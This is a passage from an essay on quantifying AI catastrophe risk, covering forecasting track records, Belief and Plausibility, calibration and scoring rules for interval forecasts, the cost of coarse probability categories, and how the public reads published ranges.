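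One way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough. Another is to use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a track record that shows skill at this kind of question.

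In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the middle half ran from nearly zero to 1%.

Track records are especially uninformative about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They estimate that reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts graded by the logarithmic score, or about a trillion graded by the Brier score. These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would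 be enough with either score, which is still far more than one person could make.

A wide interval answers only part of this argument. An interval from 0 to 0.12 covers the middle half of both groups' estimates and does not hide their disagreement. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint is that governments should not impose burdensome restrictions based on numbers that nobody can justify to the people who would bear the burden. A guess of 0.12 is no easier to justify as an upper bound than as an estimate. For every sceptic to accept the upper bound, it would probably have to be 1.

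They nevertheless recommend policies close to those an analyst with a wide interval would choose. They want governments to adopt measures that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a restriction on AI development costs 1 unit and halves the probability of catastrophe. The restriction is worthwhile only if that probability is above 0.002. With the interval from 0 to 0.12, its net value ranges from −1 to 59 units. A security measure that costs 1 unit but prevents 1.5 units of ordinary crime is worthwhile whatever the probability of catastrophe.

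One reader of the essay replied that the risk could also turn out to be high, so governments should check that their policies would help in that case too. In the example, choosing the security measure instead of the restriction would be a serious mistake if the probability were 0.12. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but this position on how to act under uncertainty does not follow from the uncertainty itself.

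Their argument is also weaker for risks with better records. Lohn points out that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics and reason about the steps involved. SaferAI's ransomware model could use such statistics to model attacks without AI, but its estimates for more capable AI still depend on judgement.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one. The answers give three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for, the evidence against, and the remaining ignorance. "Belief" is the evidence for catastrophe. "Plausibility" is that evidence plus the ignorance, or everything the evidence against has not ruled out. For the die, Belief in a star is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6.

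These questions could show why experts disagree. In a study Lohn cites, a group concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that both groups could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe.

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |
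| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Nobody asked the groups these questions, so the table shows only what is mathematically possible. The table also depends on Lohn's method of converting the three numbers into a probability, which divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. It would give about 0.5 for the concerned group and 0.25 for the sceptics, reducing the 250-fold difference to a twofold one.

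Combining experts' estimates raises a similar difficulty. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, it is 0.042 under one standard rule and 0.03 under another. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, and that they too are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Asking experts for more than a single number is still useful, because an expert who says 15% should be able to say how much of the other 85% is ignorance and how much is evidence against catastrophe.

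### Why [0, 1] cannot be wrong

Forecasters can check exact probabilities against what happens. If they give a 30% chance to each of 100 events, about 30 should occur. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends this test, called calibration, to intervals. The number of events that occur must fall between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones, inclusive. Ten forecasts of [0.1, 0.4] pass if one to four of the events occur.

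The vacuous interval [0, 1] can never be wrong. If a forecaster assigns it to each of ten events, the forecasts pass whatever happens, because the number of events that occur is always between zero and ten. Bounds are easier to state safely than an exact probability, but this also makes them harder to test. A forecaster who wants to avoid blame can widen every interval towards [0, 1].

The test can also fail a forecaster whose interval is correct. If the true probability of each of the ten events is 0.4, five or more of them will occur about 37% of the time. The test is useless for a single event because the outcome counts as 0 or 1. The interval [0.1, 0.4] then fails whether or not the event occurs, and [0, 1] always passes. Most harms in AI risk models are too rare or too new to provide the long series of outcomes the test needs.

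Betting does not solve the problem if the other side knows more. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bookmaker who must announce a buying price and a selling price for a ticket on an event. The customer already knows whether the event will occur. If the buying price is above 0 and the selling price is below 1, the customer can always choose a trade on which the bookmaker loses. The only safe choice is to buy at 0 and sell at 1, which reveals nothing about what the bookmaker believes.

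### Scoring an imprecise forecast

A good score for intervals would reward forecasters for being both right and informative. For exact probabilities, the Brier score does this. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the event occurs and q² if it does not, where q is the forecast. If the forecaster's actual belief is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. A score with this property is strictly proper.

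In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise probabilities. Singh and colleagues prove a related result in their work on truthful forecasts. If an honest report must score at least as well on average as any other report, under every distribution the forecaster considers possible, then the score must treat all forecasts alike.

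1. Someone who knows nothing considers every distribution possible, including one in which the event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Their honest report is [0, 1]. It must therefore score at least as well as every other report, whether or not the event occurs.
2. Someone whose belief is exactly 0.3 must expect to score at least as well by reporting 0.3 as by reporting [0, 1].
3. The report of 0.3 cannot do better than [0, 1] in either outcome, because of step 1. To do equally well on average, it must score the same as [0, 1] in both outcomes.

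The same reasoning applies to every belief that includes a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A scoring rule that never penalizes an honest report of ignorance therefore cannot give better scores for knowledge.

This result is a problem for Joyce, who defends sets of probabilities and also argues that the rationality of beliefs depends on their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that these two positions are incompatible.

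Singh and colleagues avoid the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker turns the reported interval into one probability by taking a weighted average of its ends, acts on it, and gives the forecaster a share of the result. If the forecaster knows the weight in advance, they can report the weighted average instead of the interval and lose nothing. The decision-maker therefore tells the forecaster only how likely each weight is, then picks one at random after receiving the report.

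The following table applies this idea to the Brier score for a forecaster who believes [0.2, 0.6], with every weight equally likely. It shows how much each report adds to the expected penalty, compared with an honest report.

| Report | Added penalty |
|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.6] | 0 |
| [0.3, 0.5] | 0.003 |
| exactly 0.4 | 0.013 |
| [0, 1] | 0.040 |

The method penalizes both false precision and excessive vagueness. It works only if the forecaster uses the same random weight to judge their own prospects, which someone strongly averse to the worst case may refuse to do. It also requires an outcome to base the payment on, so it could help with forecasts of ordinary cyberattacks but not of extinction.

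Schervish and colleagues instead ask which exact forecasts a person would be willing to give under an ordinary strictly proper score. The answer depends on the person's decision rule. Suppose they consider only two probabilities possible, 0.2 and 0.6. E-admissibility allows only those two forecasts, while maximality also allows everything in between. Someone who uses maximin with the Brier score will accept only 0.5, because it has the same penalty whatever happens. Their forecast therefore reveals very little. Even under E-admissibility, one forecast reveals only one member of the set, so the analyst must rely on the person to list the rest.

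Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that nobody can evaluate an imprecise forecast without knowing what decision it is for. In their approach, a user picks the action with the best worst case under the forecast, and the score is the resulting loss. They assume that the data come from a set of probabilities, as when groups of patients have different rates of disease. Forecasting the true set then never does worse than any other constant forecast, but a single probability sometimes does equally well. If the true set is [0.1, 0.4] and the loss is the Brier penalty, a forecast of exactly 0.4 has the same worst-case expected loss as forecasting the whole interval.

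A forecaster needs the interval when they do not know what decisions people will make. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for any constant forecast other than the true set, the true set does better in some decision problem. This is a good argument for bounds in published risk models, because a developer, an insurer and a regulator may all use the same figures for different purposes.

They also find that good scores and calibration can conflict. A calibrated forecast, in their sense, predicts the user's losses accurately, as an insurance premium should. With exact probabilities the two goals agree, but with sets of probabilities the forecast that leads to the best decisions may understate the losses. A regulator who asks for intervals should therefore say whether they are meant to guide a decision or to predict the amount of harm.

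### What coarser forecasts lose

Exact forecasts might be worthless if people cannot tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), using 888,328 forecasts from tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Participants gave numerical probabilities for questions such as who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election or whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

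Friedman and colleagues sorted these forecasts into the categories that intelligence analysts use, and compared the accuracy of the original and coarser versions. Verbs such as "we assess" divide the scale from 0 to 1 into about two categories, confidence levels into three, and standard phrases such as "very likely" into seven. The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, even though people tend to be overconfident and rounding can moderate their extreme judgements. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule, and a broad range of forecasters made useful numerical distinctions.

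Suppose forecasters are perfectly calibrated and use all probabilities equally often. Dividing the probability scale into n equal categories and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its category then raises the average Brier penalty by a fraction 1 / (2n²).

| Way of expressing uncertainty | Categories | Rise in penalty in this ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs such as "we assess" | 2 | 12.5% |
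| Confidence levels | 3 | 5.6% |
| Standard phrases | 7 | 1.0% |
| Whole percentages | 101 | 0.005% |

The loss from using seven categories looks small when measured by the Brier score, but that score is a poor measure for rare events. The lowest category would run from 0 to about 0.14, so both 0.001 and 0.048, the bounds on the probability of serious harm in the four-node example, would be replaced with its midpoint, 0.07.

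Given these findings, an analyst who widens an expert's 0.37 to [0.2, 0.6] merely to look modest is probably discarding some information. The findings do not show that exact probabilities are reliable where nobody has relevant experience, because the tournament questions resolved by a known date and forecasters could learn from the results. Rounding also differs from giving an interval because it applies the same width to every forecast, whereas a credal set can be wider where the evidence is poorer.

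Friedman and colleagues distinguish probability from confidence, which is how sound a basis the analyst has for the probability. Official reports often confuse the two. A 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election listed fourteen terms for probability but used none of them in its main judgements, which it made with "high" or "moderate" confidence instead. Giving an exact estimate together with bounds would keep the two separate.

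### How readers understand ranges

The 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia used the phrase "serious possibility" instead of numbers, which hid the board members' disagreement from readers and from the members themselves. Writing "between 20% and 80%" would have exposed the disagreement before publication. Readers would still have needed to know that the range came from members with different views rather than from uncertainty they all shared.

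Ten years later, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan for Cuban exiles to invade at the Bay of Pigs. Friedman and colleagues recount that the Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the invasion. The Chiefs had agreed on a number, so stating it would have been enough.

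Numbers do not guarantee understanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view of AI as optimistic because she put the probability of catastrophe at only 15%. Many experts would consider that extremely high.

Officials sometimes avoid ranges because they fear losing the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether uncertainty affects trust in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read short news-style texts, on topics including climate change and immigration, that expressed uncertainty in words or as a numerical range. Numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust. People's existing views influenced how much they trusted the facts, but not how they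 reacted to the uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with 10,519 participants, that used COVID-19 statistics. Adding a range reduced trust in the number slightly at most, and had no effect on trust in the source.

Earlier studies of environmental health risks found stronger and more varied reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that across several studies, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In one of these studies, about a third thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust,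 while women with more education generally wanted to see it.

These results suggest that publishing a range reduces trust only slightly, at least for familiar statistics. They are less informative about bounds on AI risk. A range around an immigration figure still gives readers a fair idea of its size, whereas the bounds on harm in the four-node example differ by a factor of 48. Even readers who trust the source completely may misread the range by assuming that its middle is the most likely value, which a credal set does not imply.

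### Quoting one end

Wide bounds also let people with an interest in the result choose which bound to quote. In the four-node example, a developer could say that the risk of serious harm may be as low as one in a thousand, a critic could say that it may be nearly one in twenty, and both would be correct. With the recalculated ransomware model, they could choose between an annual loss of $25,000 and one of $45 billion.

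The upper bound is more newsworthy than the lower. Lohn expects that the high degree of ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policy. If nothing has ruled out a catastrophe, its upper probability is 1, and a headline could report this as a finding about AI when it only reflects a lack of evidence. A developer can exploit the same ignorance by pointing out that the lower bound is zero.

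A single number does not prevent this kind of selection, since each side can commission its own model or quote the expert it prefers. With published bounds, both figures at least come from the same calculation, and anyone can look up the one that was left out. An analyst can make selective quotation harder by stating the assumptions behind each bound. The upper bound of 0.048 requires a 60% chance that the model is capable, a 40% chance that its safeguards fail, and a 20% chance of serious harm if both are true. A developer who rejects that bound has to say which figure is too high, and a critic who quotes it has to defend all three.
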